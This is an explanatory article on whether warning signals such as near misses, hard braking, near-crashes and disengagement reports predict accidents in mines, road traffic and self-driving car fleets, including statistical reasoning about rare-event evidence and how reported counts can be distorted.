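# Early warning signals before accidents in deployed autonomous systems

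## What it means for a signal to predict an accident

An autonomous system is a machine or program that acts without a person approving each step. Examples include self-driving cars, share-trading programs, the automatic controls of refineries and fuel depots, and AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. After most serious accidents with such systems, investigators find earlier trouble, such as a close call or an alert that nobody opened. A warning signal is an observation like these, available before an accident, that could have raised someone's estimate of the accident's probability.

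Whether a signal predicts accidents depends on how often it also appears when no accident follows. Showing this is harder than finding the signal after an accident. *Near-miss management systems and observability-in-depth* (Gnoni and Saleh, 2017), a review of how hazardous industries learn from close calls, reports that investigators found repeated forerunners of the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, and similar ones before the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. Those may well have been warnings that people should have acted on. But any large technical operation produces anomalies all the time, and flights that land safely don't prompt inquiries.

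### What counts as a signal

A near miss is an event that caused no serious harm but would have if circumstances had been slightly different, such as a car running a red light when the crossing is empty. Gnoni and Saleh describe an accident as a sequence of increasingly hazardous events, and a near miss as a sequence that stops just before the end. They concede that how close to the end a sequence must come to count as a near miss is partly subjective.

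One signal specific to self-driving cars is the disengagement, a switch from automated to human driving because the system failed or the driver judged it necessary for safety. Once the driver has braked, nobody knows for certain what the car would have done. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock from the American research institute RAND, describes how developers reconstruct the event afterwards and estimate whether a crash would have followed. A disengagement may have been a near miss or a nervous driver taking over unnecessarily, and developers judge which it was from their own analysis.

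System alerts are messages that software sends when a quantity crosses a limit, such as the level in a tank or the size of a trade. They appear in the operator's logs immediately, though a person may not have read them. Statistical anomalies are harder to see because no single event looks alarming, and the pattern appears only when someone computes a statistic across many events.

Complaints from staff, or from outsiders such as passengers and neighbours, are another kind of signal. They are hard to count because they come in words, but outsiders' complaints have the advantage that the company did not produce them. Gnoni and Saleh describe a trade-off in reporting schemes for staff. Anonymity encourages people to come forward, while named reports allow follow-up questions but make reporters worry about liability.

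A warning signal may or may not be a precursor, an earlier event that shares part of the causal chain of a later accident. If a valve sticks in March, then sticks again in June and floods the tank, the March event was a precursor. A poor housekeeping score at the plant is only a general sign of poor safety. It might justify more concern about the plant, but an engineer can't use it to decide which part to replace. The two kinds of signal can also conflict. In November 2026 California regulators barred Waymo's driverless taxis from freeways over repeated construction-zone incidents, despite the company's low overall crash rate, as Sataua reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

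Some precursors are conditions that have no effect until something else goes wrong. Gnoni and Saleh call these accident pathogens and give the example of a nuclear plant whose emergency power has failed while the main supply still works. Every reading of the plant's output is normal, but the plant is one fault away from serious trouble.

A precursor shares causes with a later accident, so only that accident can confirm that an event was one. NASA's definition, which Gnoni and Saleh quote, avoids the wait by requiring that the event's causes be "discernible from its occurrence today". Calling an event a precursor is therefore a forecast that may turn out to be wrong.

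### Leading and lagging indicators

Safety managers distinguish lagging indicators, which count past harm, from leading indicators, which are used to predict future accidents. The usual lagging indicator in American workplaces is the total recordable injury rate, which counts injuries that need more than basic first aid. *Tracking Safety Leading Indicators to Improve DOT Employee Safety Performance* (2025), a National Academies study for state transport departments, includes as a leading indicator the number of close calls that workers report per 200,000 hours of work, roughly a year's work for 100 people. Dividing by hours accounts for exposure, the amount of activity, which can also be measured in miles or agent runs. Without that adjustment, a site that doubles its workforce looks twice as dangerous.

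Researchers have identified more than 300 leading indicators for construction alone, according to a National Academies study, and many of them simply count safety activities such as meetings and inspections. Some critics cited in the study call the relation between these counts and injuries arbitrary. Their criticism is fair, because workers can still be hurt at a site that holds a safety talk every morning. Until someone has checked a measure against later harm, nobody knows whether it predicts accidents.

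Whether an indicator is leading or lagging depends on the outcome being considered. A count of minor crashes is a lagging indicator of minor crashes but may be a leading indicator of deaths. A rise in reported close calls can be a bad sign, if the work has become more dangerous, or a good one, if people have become more willing to report.

### Why anyone needs proxies

The obvious alternative is to skip the signals and count the accidents themselves. For rare accidents this fails, and the arithmetic is short.

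Suppose every mile of driving carries the same small chance p of a death, independently of every other mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that its true rate is below p, a fleet needs a clean run so long that a fleet with rate p would manage it only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). The numerator is −2.996, and for small p the denominator is about −p, so n ≈ 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. By the same rule, after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. For an AI agent that has finished 1,000 runs without a serious error, that limit is about one serious error every 333 runs.

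Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to American roads. Human drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so p is 0.0000000109 and 3/p comes to about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need some 12.5 years to cover that distance. This is the lenient version of the test, since it assumes that nobody dies and asks only whether the cars are no worse than people. Stricter questions take far longer, and questions about commoner events take far less:

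| Miles needed, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| To show a rate no worse than human drivers', with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show a rate 20% better than human drivers' (with 80% power) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The 80% power in the last row means an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists.

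If a young fleet has driven 10 million miles without a fatal crash, its death rate is probably below 30 per 100 million miles. That upper limit is more than 27 times the human rate, so the record provides almost no reassurance about fatal crashes.

Ten years after the RAND report, Waymo is close to the 275 million miles that the report's zero-failure formula requires. The company reported in September 2026 that its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. But the formula applies only if there have been no deaths. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), a review of 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, mentions a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a turning Waymo, landed in the path of another car and died. Kalra and Paddock also give a general formula that allows for failures, and one death raises the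 requirement to about 435 million miles. The death counts regardless of fault because the human benchmark also includes every death.

Waymo's safety page, with data through March 2026, still gave no separate figure for deaths because the company had driven too few miles to test one. Waymo instead compared injuries and airbag deployments, which were numerous enough to use. Its cars had 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.91 for human drivers in the same areas. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, reached a similar result with far less driving. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile over about 50 million driverless miles.

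When an outcome is rare, a single event can greatly change the result. A report from Hunter College and the group Open Plans put Waymo's rate of crashes involving death or serious injury at 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. The newsletter Changing Lanes pointed out that one incident makes up a third of the evidence for that figure.

Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list of safety engineers, raises a deeper objection to counting miles. He argues that every software update and every change in road conditions potentially invalidates previous experience. The formula assumes a single p, but a fleet whose software changes every few weeks may have a different p after each update. If it does, miles driven on earlier versions don't measure the current p.

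Anyone who wants to judge the danger before deaths accumulate has to watch a proxy, a more frequent event that should rise and fall with deaths but sometimes won't. In 48 of the 78 crashes that Understanding AI reviewed, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. A change in the crash total might therefore reflect other people's driving more than Waymo's software.

### The four cells

Testing a signal as a proxy for accidents requires dividing a system's operation into periods, such as days, and tabulating them by whether the signal appeared and whether an accident followed. The table below uses invented figures for a million periods.

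| | Accident | No accident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 80 | 49,995 | 50,075 |
| No signal | 20 | 949,905 | 949,925 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The assumed base rate, which is how often accidents happen per unit of exposure before taking any signal into account, is 1 in 10,000. The signal comes before 80% of accidents, but it also appears in 5% of periods without an accident.

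Accident reports fill only the "Accident" column, so they can't show on their own whether a signal predicts accidents. An investigator who collected all 100 reports would learn that the signal came first in 80 of them. But if the signal had also been present in 80% of the uneventful periods, it would carry no information about whether an accident was coming, and the 100 reports would be the same. Filling the "No accident" column requires records of ordinary days, which is why studies of large samples, including one of mines, are so valuable.

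Hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how likely a known outcome looked beforehand, makes it harder to notice that an analysis leaves out the periods without accidents. An investigator who knows which pump failed searches the logs for that pump, and the alert that mattered stands out. To the operators on the day, it was one of some 50,000 that looked alike. The bias also affects how investigators classify signals. After a crash, a vague complaint about "the software" becomes a warning about the exact fault that caused it. A partial defence is to write down what counts as the signal first, then search the quiet periods with the same definition and the same diligence, though few inquiries have the time or the mandate to do so.

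### From a signal to a decision

The likelihood ratio measures how much more often a signal appears before accidents than when no accident follows. Here it is 80% divided by 5%, or 16, and many real alarms would have a lower ratio. Yet only 80 of the 50,075 signals in the table, or about 1 in 626, preceded an accident.

A likelihood ratio multiplies the odds of an accident. If those odds start at 1 to 9,999, a signal with a likelihood ratio of 16 raises them to 16 to 9,999, so an accident is still very unlikely. The rarer the accident, the more false alarms even a good signal produces for each correct warning.

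How to respond to a 1-in-626 chance of an accident depends on what the response and the accident would cost. If an accident costs $10 million, each signal represents an expected loss of about $16,000. A $500 inspection that finds the fault only half the time is worth making, because it saves about $8,000 on average. A $200,000 shutdown loses money even if it prevents the accident every time, because the operator would shut down some 50,000 times to avoid 80 accidents. The staff would switch the alarm off long before that. If the accident costs $1 billion, the same signal justifies spending up to $1.6 million, so the shutdown is worthwhile.

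The cheap inspection also produces more evidence. Suppose a bad inspection result is also 16 times as likely before an accident as at other times, and that the inspection's errors are unrelated to the alarm's. Together, the signal and the bad result raise the probability of an accident to about 1 in 40. The expected loss is then around $250,000, so a $200,000 shutdown begins to make sense. This calculation depends on the errors being unrelated. If the inspector reads the same faulty sensor that set off the alarm, the inspection adds no evidence.

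The same arithmetic helps managers decide where to put a stop rule, a threshold set in advance at which operation halts without further debate. A stop rule triggered by a single alert of the kind in the table would halt the system on one day in twenty.

### When people start to manage the signal

So far we have assumed that a signal keeps its meaning however closely people watch it. In a 1975 paper, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. *goodharts law or duck shoving* (2025), an essay on the remark and its later use, describes the background, in which British banks responded to controls by creating instruments that the official measure of money did not count. The best-known wording is Marilyn Strathern's from 1997, which FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart’s Law* quotes as "when a measure becomes a target,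 it ceases to be a good measure".

The four-cell table helps show how rewarding low counts does damage. Suppose staff respond by leaving a random half of all signals out of the log. The likelihood ratio stays at 16, but 60 of the 100 accidents now have no recorded warning, up from 20. The damage is worse if staff mainly leave out the serious signals, which cause the most paperwork. The signal might then appear before only 20% of accidents and in 4% of quiet periods, which lowers the ratio to 5. The total count also falls by a fifth, which looks like progress on a chart. Disengagement counts can be distorted this way because the company that reports them also decides when its drivers should take over.

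After an accident, four facts about an earlier signal are worth establishing. The first is what the signal was, described in terms someone could have applied before the accident. The second is who held it, because an alert in a contractor's log and a complaint held by a regulator call for different remedies. The third is the lead time between the signal becoming available and the accident, which limits what anyone could have done. A few minutes allow little more than an automatic cut-off, while several months allow a redesign. The fourth is how well the signal matches the failure that followed, which is the judgment hindsight distorts most.

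Finally, it matters what the people who had the signal did about it. They may have ignored it, acted on it, or found a way to lower the count. Sometimes they announced a repair and the same failure came back. These recurrences deserve particular attention because the operator had accepted that the problem was real but misjudged its cause or extent.

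## Near misses and later deaths in large samples

Testing a signal against quiet periods requires records from sites where nothing went wrong. Few industries collect these, but American mining does. Every mine must send the federal regulator, the Mine Safety and Health Administration, a quarterly report of the hours its staff worked, whether or not it had an accident. Mines must also report certain dangerous events, such as a gas explosion, a roof fall or a hoist failure, even if nobody was hurt.

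### American mines, 2006 to 2017

In *Lagging or leading?*, Yorio, Haas and colleagues (2020) used these records to follow 24,910 mines over twelve years. Nearly half were sand and gravel operations, and 18% were coal mines. The average mine logged about 36,000 hours of work a year, or about 18 full-time employees' worth. The researchers entered zeros for any year in which an active mine had no incidents on file.

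The mines reported 469 deaths. Most of these were single deaths, but the Upper Big Branch disaster of 2010 killed 29 people, and a few events of that size could have distorted the statistics. The researchers therefore recorded only whether a mine had any deaths in a given year, which gave them 413 fatal events.

They then asked whether a mine's incidents in one year predicted a fatal event there in the next. The model controls for hours worked:

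log odds of a fatal event in year t = B₀ + B₁ × (near misses in year t − 1) + B₂ × log(hours worked in year t)

Raising e to the power B₁ gives the odds ratio, the factor by which each extra near miss multiplies the odds of a fatal event. The researchers fitted the same model separately for three kinds of injury.

| Incidents in the previous year | Total over the study | Odds ratio per extra incident | 95% confidence interval |
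|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses | 13,754 | 1.03 | 1.01 to 1.05 |
| Reportable injuries, no lost or restricted days | 29,534 | 1.04 | 1.01 to 1.07 |
| Injuries with lost or restricted days | 60,735 | 1.02 | 1.01 to 1.03 |
| Permanently disabling injuries | 1,010 | 1.13 | 0.83 to 1.54 |

Each extra near miss raised the odds of a fatal event the next year by 3%, and each reportable injury raised them by 4%. Disabling injuries had the highest odds ratio of the four but did not significantly predict fatal events, because there were so few of these injuries that the data fit a large increase in risk or a decrease about equally well.

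Each extra near miss multiplies the odds of a fatal event by 1.03, so ten extra near misses imply about 34% higher odds (1.03¹⁰), with a confidence interval of roughly 10% to 63%. The study's totals and averages imply about 180,000 mine-years, with a fatal event in around 1 mine-year in 430. Ten extra near misses would raise a mine from that average risk to about 1 in 320. A mine would need about 94 extra near misses to raise the odds 16-fold, as the invented alarm in the four-cell table did. The most any mine reported in a single year was 95.

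A signal this weak could help a regulator choose which mines to inspect, since it shifts attention towards somewhat riskier sites, but it could not tell a manager whether to halt work. Hours worked, the measure of exposure, predicted fatal events better than any of the incident counts.

Even the 3% may overstate what near misses add. The model adjusts for hours but not for the type of mine. Underground coal mines have roofs that can fall and gas that can explode, while gravel pits have neither, so their death rates per hour probably differ. Some of the association could therefore come from differences between coal mines and gravel pits, which would not help a coal mine manager tell whether this year's near misses are a bad sign for next year.

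Grouping the data by calendar year also makes the lead time imprecise. A near miss on 31 December counts as a warning of a death the next day, and so does one that came almost two years before the death. A near miss in March followed by a death in June doesn't count, because both fall in the same year. The study tests whether mines with many near misses remain dangerous into the following year, and would not detect a burst of near misses in the weeks before a disaster.

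An earlier paper, *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018), provides a partial check with an overlapping sample of more than 25,000 establishments from 2000 to 2012. Near misses again predicted fatal events, but the injury results were reversed, with disabling injuries significant and the two milder kinds not. Of the four signals, only near misses were significant in both periods.

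### More reports after a death

Yorio and colleagues also ran the analysis in reverse, using fatal events to predict the next year's incidents. After a fatal event, near-miss reports were 1.67 times as high (confidence interval 1.25 to 2.22). Injuries were only 8% to 21% higher, depending on the kind, and none of those differences was statistically significant.

Yorio and colleagues think that reports of near misses rose after a death because people became more willing to report them. The figures fit this explanation, since injuries should have risen too if the mines had become more dangerous. A roof fall in an empty tunnel is easier to leave off the record than a miner's broken arm, until a roof fall kills a colleague. The legal duty to report such events already existed before the death.

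That explanation isn't certain, because the comparison is between mines that had a death and mines that didn't. Coal mines might have more deaths and more roof falls than other mines every year, so comparing each mine with its own earlier record would be a better test. But if the explanation is partly right, a near-miss count depends on both how dangerous a mine is and how willing people are to report, and a low count before a death may mean only that nobody was filing reports.

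Candid reporting can reverse the relationship between reported incidents and deaths. Yorio and colleagues cite research on commercial aviation in which more reported incidents were associated with fewer deaths. They also cite construction studies in which efforts to push already low injury numbers towards zero were associated with a greater likelihood of deaths. One explanation is that pressure for good figures teaches people to keep quiet about risks.

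### Hard braking on road segments

Sensors avoid this problem because they don't depend on anyone's willingness to report. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Google researchers, counted hard-braking events, in which a car slows more sharply than a set threshold, in cars running Android Auto, Google's in-car software. It compared these events with about 1.7 million police-reported crashes over ten years on some 100,000 road segments in California and 65,500 in Virginia.

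Road segments with a hard-braking event were 18 times as common as those with a reported crash, so braking data could provide information about roads with too few crashes to analyse.

The researchers used negative binomial regression, a method for counts that vary more than chance alone would produce. The model multiplies each segment's exposure (its length, traffic and years of crash data) by a crash rate that depends on how often cars brake hard there. It also adjusts for road type, number of lanes, ramps and bends.

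Segments with more hard braking had more crashes per mile driven in both states, but the association was much stronger in Virginia. The coefficient on the logarithm of the braking rate was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If these are natural logarithms, doubling the braking rate was associated with a 17% higher crash rate in Virginia and a 1.4% higher rate in California. Both results are statistically significant, but even a trivial effect can be statistically significant in a sample this large.

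Li and colleagues illustrate their finding with a merge between the 101 and 880 freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area. It had more than 80 crashes in ten years, and its braking rate is over 70 times the average for California freeways. Yet by the model's California coefficient, 70 times as much braking corresponds to only about 9% more crashes, while the presence of a ramp corresponds to about 3.5 times as many. Adjusting for ramps probably reduces the estimated effect of braking, since awkward merges cause both braking and crashes. Even so, someone who already had a map of California's ramps would learn little about crash risk from the braking data.

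The study's braking data come from September 2025, after the crashes, although its title refers to a leading indicator. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the relationship to features that stay fairly stable, such as road layout and local driving habits. The result shows that dangerous places tend to have more hard braking. Nobody has yet used these data to forecast future crashes.

A result about places also may not hold for vehicles. Thousands of drivers pass through the same merge, so their individual habits largely average out. But those habits are what differ between two cars, or between two versions of a self-driving program. One version might brake hard often because it follows too closely. Another might do so because its developers programmed it to stop for anything doubtful, which could make it safer, at least for whoever is in front. A third might rarely brake hard because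 it fails to detect obstacles.

Roads also change slowly, so last month's hard braking at a merge is still evidence about that merge. But a software update can change overnight how sharply a car brakes. To use hard braking as a warning about a program, its developer would have to show that versions that braked hard more often went on to have more crashes on the same routes.

### Near-crashes as substitutes for crashes

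Naturalistic driving studies observe individual drivers by fitting ordinary people's cars with cameras and sensors and recording them as they drive as usual. Over a year, the 100-Car study captured 69 crashes on video and identified 760 near-crashes, defined as events in which someone had to brake or swerve close to the vehicle's limits to avoid a collision.

Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*, asked whether near-crashes could be used as a substitute for crashes. Among 234 drivers, each additional near-crash was associated with 23% more crashes. This figure isn't comparable to the 3% in mining. The near-crashes and crashes came from the same year, in no particular order, so the result isn't a forecast. The model also doesn't adjust for miles driven. This matters because only 109 of the drivers were the cars' main users, and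 someone who borrowed a car for a weekend had little chance of either kind of event.

The videos also showed that the driver didn't react at all in the last seconds of 34% of crashes, compared with 5% of near-crashes. The contrast was sharpest when the danger was the vehicle in front. All nine such cases in which the driver didn't react ended in a crash, while in all 377 near-crashes of this type the driver braked, swerved or accelerated.

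Guo and colleagues argue that a near-crash and a crash can have the same causes and differ only in the final reaction. This view is reasonable for studying the danger of icy roads, but less useful for judging whether a particular driver, human or automated, will react next time, because near-crashes are mostly cases in which the reaction worked. Counts of hard braking have the same limitation, since they miss drivers who don't see the obstacle and so don't brake.

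Crashes and near-crashes also arose from a different mix of situations. Coming up behind a slower vehicle moving at constant speed produced 155 near-crashes, a fifth of the total, and no crashes. Losing control at excessive speed produced five crashes and only two near-crashes. Reversing produced three crashes and no near-crashes. A driver could improve a near-crash score considerably by leaving more room behind slow traffic, without addressing the situations that led to crashes in this study.

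Guo and colleagues use an invented example to show how adding near-crashes to crash data can affect estimates of risk. Suppose distracted drivers account for 10 crashes and 50 samples of normal driving, and attentive drivers for 5 crashes and 100 samples. The odds ratio for distraction is (10 × 100) / (5 × 50), or 4. Suppose the analysis then includes 45 near-crashes. If 30 involve distracted drivers and 15 involve attentive ones, the same proportion as the crashes, the odds ratio stays at 4 and the larger sample makes it more precise. If 15 involve distracted drivers and 30 involve attentive ones, the odds ratio falls to 1.43 and is no longer statistically significant, so researchers would miss a real danger.

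In the real data, estimates of how much each factor raised risk were always lower when near-crashes were included than when only crashes were counted. Guo and colleagues conclude that near-crashes are useful in small studies if researchers treat the estimates as lower bounds. That seems fair for the factors they tested, but this was one study of 69 crashes, and the bias may not be consistent elsewhere.

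Jonasson and Rootzén (2014), in *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies*, were less satisfied with the same data. They used extreme value statistics, which estimate the chance of rare events from the most severe of the common ones. In cases where the study car hit or almost hit the vehicle ahead, they found a severe discrepancy between the crashes and the near-crashes, and concluded that those crashes had little relevance for improving traffic safety. The study counted any contact that measurably transferred energy, at any speed, so a "crash" could be less serious than a near-crash on a motorway.

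Separating near-crashes by severity may help, although severity is a matter of judgment when there is no impact to measure. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (July 2026), from the National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence, reported on 2,000 near-crashes from a larger naturalistic study, which reviewers had rated by hand. It found near-crashes useful for studying events of moderate and high severity, but called for further work to improve their validity as surrogates for extreme crashes, which matter most for predicting deaths.

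Automatic measures have a similar weakness. A common one is time to collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or course. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) notes that many encounters below 1.5 seconds end safely, and that researchers don't agree on which threshold indicates danger. According to the paper, such measures reliably rank encounters by severity but don't reliably estimate the absolute risk of a crash. A review by Salah, Li and Wang (2026), *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, adds that no single measure works for every kind of conflict. For example, the simplest form of time to collision suits cars in the same lane, but crossing paths need a different calculation.

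### Do minor and serious accidents share causes?

The belief that small incidents warn of large ones owes much to H. W. Heinrich, who studied industrial accident records from insurance companies in the 1930s. His "safety triangle" has one serious injury at the top, 29 minor injuries below it and 300 accidents without injury at the base. Yorio and Moore separate two ideas that later writers drew from it. One is that minor incidents outnumber serious ones in this triangular pattern, and the other is that minor and serious incidents have similar causes.

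Minor accidents can outnumber serious ones without sharing their causes. Paper cuts in an office outnumber deaths from electrocution, but preventing paper cuts won't prevent electrocutions. If the causes do overlap, reducing minor accidents should reduce serious ones roughly in proportion.

*Heinrich's pyramid and occupational safety* (2018) tested this proportion on more than 50,000 Chilean companies over 28 months. If the triangle is valid, the ratio of serious to minor accidents should stay the same when the accident rate falls. The ratio changed, so the strict theory failed, but the discrepancy was small enough for the study to call the triangle valid for practical purposes. It recommends using minor accidents as a signal of a firm's overall safety performance, which is closer to ranking firms than to forecasting a particular disaster.

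The answer can also depend on how researchers define severity. According to an interview in ISHN's *The safety triangle*, the triangle appeared in the mining data when Yorio and Moore ranked injuries by working days lost, but not when they used the regulator's severity categories.

Critics say the triangle theory has diverted attention from what kills people. Taubitz, global safety director at General Motors in the late 1980s, says in Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* that the exposures that led to deaths there had nothing to do with sprains and strains. He says belief in the triangle was "a huge barrier" when he and his colleagues took this to senior management. The US Chemical Safety Board concluded after the Texas City refinery explosion that injury rates do not effectively predict a facility's risk of catastrophe.

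A finding by Bellamy (2015), which Yorio and colleagues cite, partly settles the dispute. Bellamy examined 23,000 serious reportable incidents and concluded that minor events can reveal the causes of severe ones, but only within the same category of hazard. A dropped spanner may help explain accidents with falling objects, but not gas leaks. This would also help explain why near misses were relatively good predictors in mining, where reportable events include explosions and roof falls, which could easily have killed someone.

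The Construction Industry Institute, a research body at the University of Texas at Austin, tried to identify such events by their physical energy. For its 2016 report, *Precursors of High-impact, Low-frequency Events, Including Fatalities*, researchers used written accounts to estimate the energy involved in 505 injuries. Very few deaths or near-fatal injuries involved less than 1,500 foot-pounds, about the energy of an average man falling eight feet. A near miss above that level is a more plausible precursor of a death than any number of minor injuries, such as cut fingers.

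The team then took 19 high-energy jobs. Nine had ended safely, seven in a near miss and three in a death or disabling injury. Experts read descriptions of the conditions before each outcome, without being told the outcome, and in 84% of cases most of them correctly predicted whether the job would go wrong. They couldn't distinguish the fatal or disabling cases from the near misses. The institute takes this as evidence that both have the same precursors, which would support using high-energy near misses as warnings. But with only three cases in the worst group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

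The project also produced a stop rule, under which supervisors score a high-energy job on 16 warning signs, including fatigue, schedule pressure and the lack of a barrier, and halt it if the score reaches 4. The scorecard classified all ten further test cases correctly, but nine were near misses, so predicting trouble for every job would have got nine right. None of the cases involved a death, and only one was a safe job, which is far too few to show how often the rule would stop work unnecessarily.

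### The wider evidence on leading indicators

Companies track many other leading indicators, such as training, audits and staff attitudes to safety. For *Scoping Review of the Effectiveness of Leading Indicators for Improving Safety Outcomes*, Ferrante di Ruffano, Watkins and colleagues (2024) searched for studies that compared any such measure with later or current harm at work. Of 4,339 records, 48 qualified, mostly from construction and energy.

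Of the 48 studies, 47 reported some benefit. The reviewers checked the basis for those findings, accepting evidence of an association in 27 studies and calling the result unclear in 20. For example, all 15 studies of a new guideline, tool or process reported an association with better safety outcomes, but only three reported whether it was statistically significant. Many studies ran several analyses, and none of them found an effect in every analysis.

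Every study was observational, so none could establish that improving an indicator would prevent accidents. The reviewers judged 41 of the 48 studies to have a moderate or high risk of bias. The studies' measures also differed too much to pool, and many applied to a single company. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues suggest that, for now, organisations may benefit most from indicators tailored to their own main safety controls.

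The review contains little direct evidence on near misses as predictors. Eight of the studies treated them as an outcome, one of the harms that a safety programme should reduce.

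## California's disengagement reports

Self-driving cars have had their own public near-miss count. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) collected disengagement reports covering tests on public roads from 2014 onwards. Each company reported annually how many miles its test cars had driven themselves, how many disengagements occurred and why. Dividing the miles by the disengagements gives a simple score, which makes it tempting to rank the companies. The DMV abolished the reports in April 2026 because, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, they "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

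### Who decided what counted

California's old rule counted a disengagement when the system detected a failure or when safety required the driver to take over immediately, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators.

System failures are fairly objective, since the car's software logs its own faults. Takeovers for safety depend on the driver's split-second judgment and on the company's unhurried judgment when it prepares the report.

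Google's first report, covering September 2014 to November 2015, shows how much the number of reported disengagements depends on the company's judgment. Google told the DMV that its cars left autonomous mode many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons, but it reported only 341 disengagements. To decide which driver takeovers to count, it replayed them in a simulator to work out what the car would have done.

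Apple first used a broad definition of disengagement, then added a narrower one. For 2018 it reported 69,510 disengagements in 79,745 miles, or one every 1.1 miles. It also told the DMV that it had begun to count "important" disengagements separately, meaning those that might have led to a safety problem or a traffic violation. It had counted 28 of these in 56,135 miles since July, or one every 2,005 miles. The narrower definition increased Apple's miles per disengagement by a factor of more than 1,700.

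Even the DMV was inconsistent about its own rule. In 2026, it described the old reports as covering any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary and routine ones, but the definition in the Assembly's briefing is much narrower. A company acting in good faith could have defended either reading.

### Identical cars, tenfold difference

Suppose companies A and B use the same driving system and equally cautious drivers. The drivers take control 10 times per 1,000 miles on city streets and twice on quiet suburban roads. Company A tests only in the city and reports every takeover. Company B does three quarters of its driving in the suburbs and reports only the quarter of takeovers that its simulator classes as dangerous.

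| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| City miles | 100,000 | 25,000 |
| Suburban miles | 0 | 75,000 |
| Takeovers | 1,000 | 400 |
| Reported disengagements | 1,000 | 100 |
| Miles per disengagement | 100 | 1,000 |

The choice of roads accounts for a factor of 2.5 and the definition of a disengagement for a factor of 4. If B's system were twice as bad as A's on every road, B would still report 500 miles per disengagement, five times A's figure.

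### Other ways to improve the score

Real failures vary with the type of street. In January 2023 San Francisco's transportation authority told state regulators that failures reported by the public were concentrated downtown, at intersections and on streets with buses or bicycle routes. Some of that pattern may arise because more people are around in those places to notice a stalled car. Sinha, Chand and colleagues (2021), in *Crash and disengagement data of autonomous vehicles on public roads in California*, warn that moving into unfamiliar areas can change a company's disengagement rate, and recommend that the reports describe the testing area. Without that information, a company's software can seem to have got worse when the company has moved to harder streets.

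A company can also test in another state, where its disengagements don't count toward California's total. Pony.ai, a developer whose permits California had suspended twice, has since moved its operations out of the state. Nothing suggests that it left to protect its disengagement figures, but California's reports no longer cover its testing.

Drivers can lower the count by waiting longer before they take over. Uber, for example, set a target for the miles its Arizona test cars drove between interventions. Such a target gives everyone involved a reason to hope the car will recover without help. Waiting is also the most dangerous way to lower the count, because the driver may wait too long. The reports don't show when a driver held back, because they list only takeovers that happened.

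The largest gap in the reporting requirement was that it applied only to cars under a testing permit. A company with a deployment permit could run a commercial service without reporting its disengagements. All companies combined drove about 9 million test miles in California in the year to November 2025, while Waymo alone drove 32.3 million miles with passengers between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. As Waymo's service grew, the reports covered a shrinking share of the driving that exposed the public to risk.

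Manufacturers also didn't have to report disengagements in cars sold with driver assistance. California DMV's *Modified Regulatory Text* (2026) shows that the old definition of an autonomous test vehicle excluded systems that can't perform the whole driving task. Tesla markets Full Self-Driving as a feature the driver must supervise, so it didn't have to report its customers' takeovers. The new definition also covers cars designed with the goal of driving themselves, and lets the DMV use demonstrations and media reports to decide which cars qualify.

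None of these examples is proven gaming. Google and Apple told the DMV how they counted, and the law exempted Waymo's commercial service. Proof would require something like an internal log of takeovers that met the definition but weren't reported to the DMV, or an instruction to drivers to hold back from taking over. Goodhart's law can operate without dishonesty, though. Managers who like a high score will find the narrower definition more reasonable, and may sincerely believe it is.

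### Disengagements and crashes

Researchers had to convert the reports into a usable dataset before they could find out whether disengagements predict crashes. Sinha and colleagues spent more than three months on this, partly because some companies had sent in scanned handwriting. Two of them extracted the data independently and disagreed on fewer than 2% of entries. The dataset contains disengagements from 2014 to 2019 and 259 crashes up to March 2020.

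The test car was at fault in 12% of these crashes, or about 31. It was standing still in 43% of them, and 61% were rear-end collisions. Disengagements mostly reflect the test car's weaknesses, while most of the crashes began with somebody else's mistake, so even an accurate disengagement count might have predicted the crash total badly. Fault is an imperfect guide, though, because a car that brakes for no reason can cause a rear-end collision for which the driver behind is blamed.

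The test car was at fault in 31 crashes, or about one per company across a few dozen companies. Counting only these crashes would be fairer, but there are too few to rank the companies by crash rate, let alone to compare that ranking with their disengagements. Only 54% of the 259 crashes happened in autonomous mode.

Several groups have nevertheless fitted statistical models to the California data. One model, summarised by Sinha and colleagues, divides events into those with no disengagement, those with a disengagement but no crash, and those with both. In this model, disengagements became less common over time, and problems with the driving system or the behaviour of other road users made a disengagement without a crash more likely. These results help describe the circumstances of each outcome, but they don't show whether a company with many disengagements this year will have more crashes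 next year, which is how researchers tested near misses in mines.

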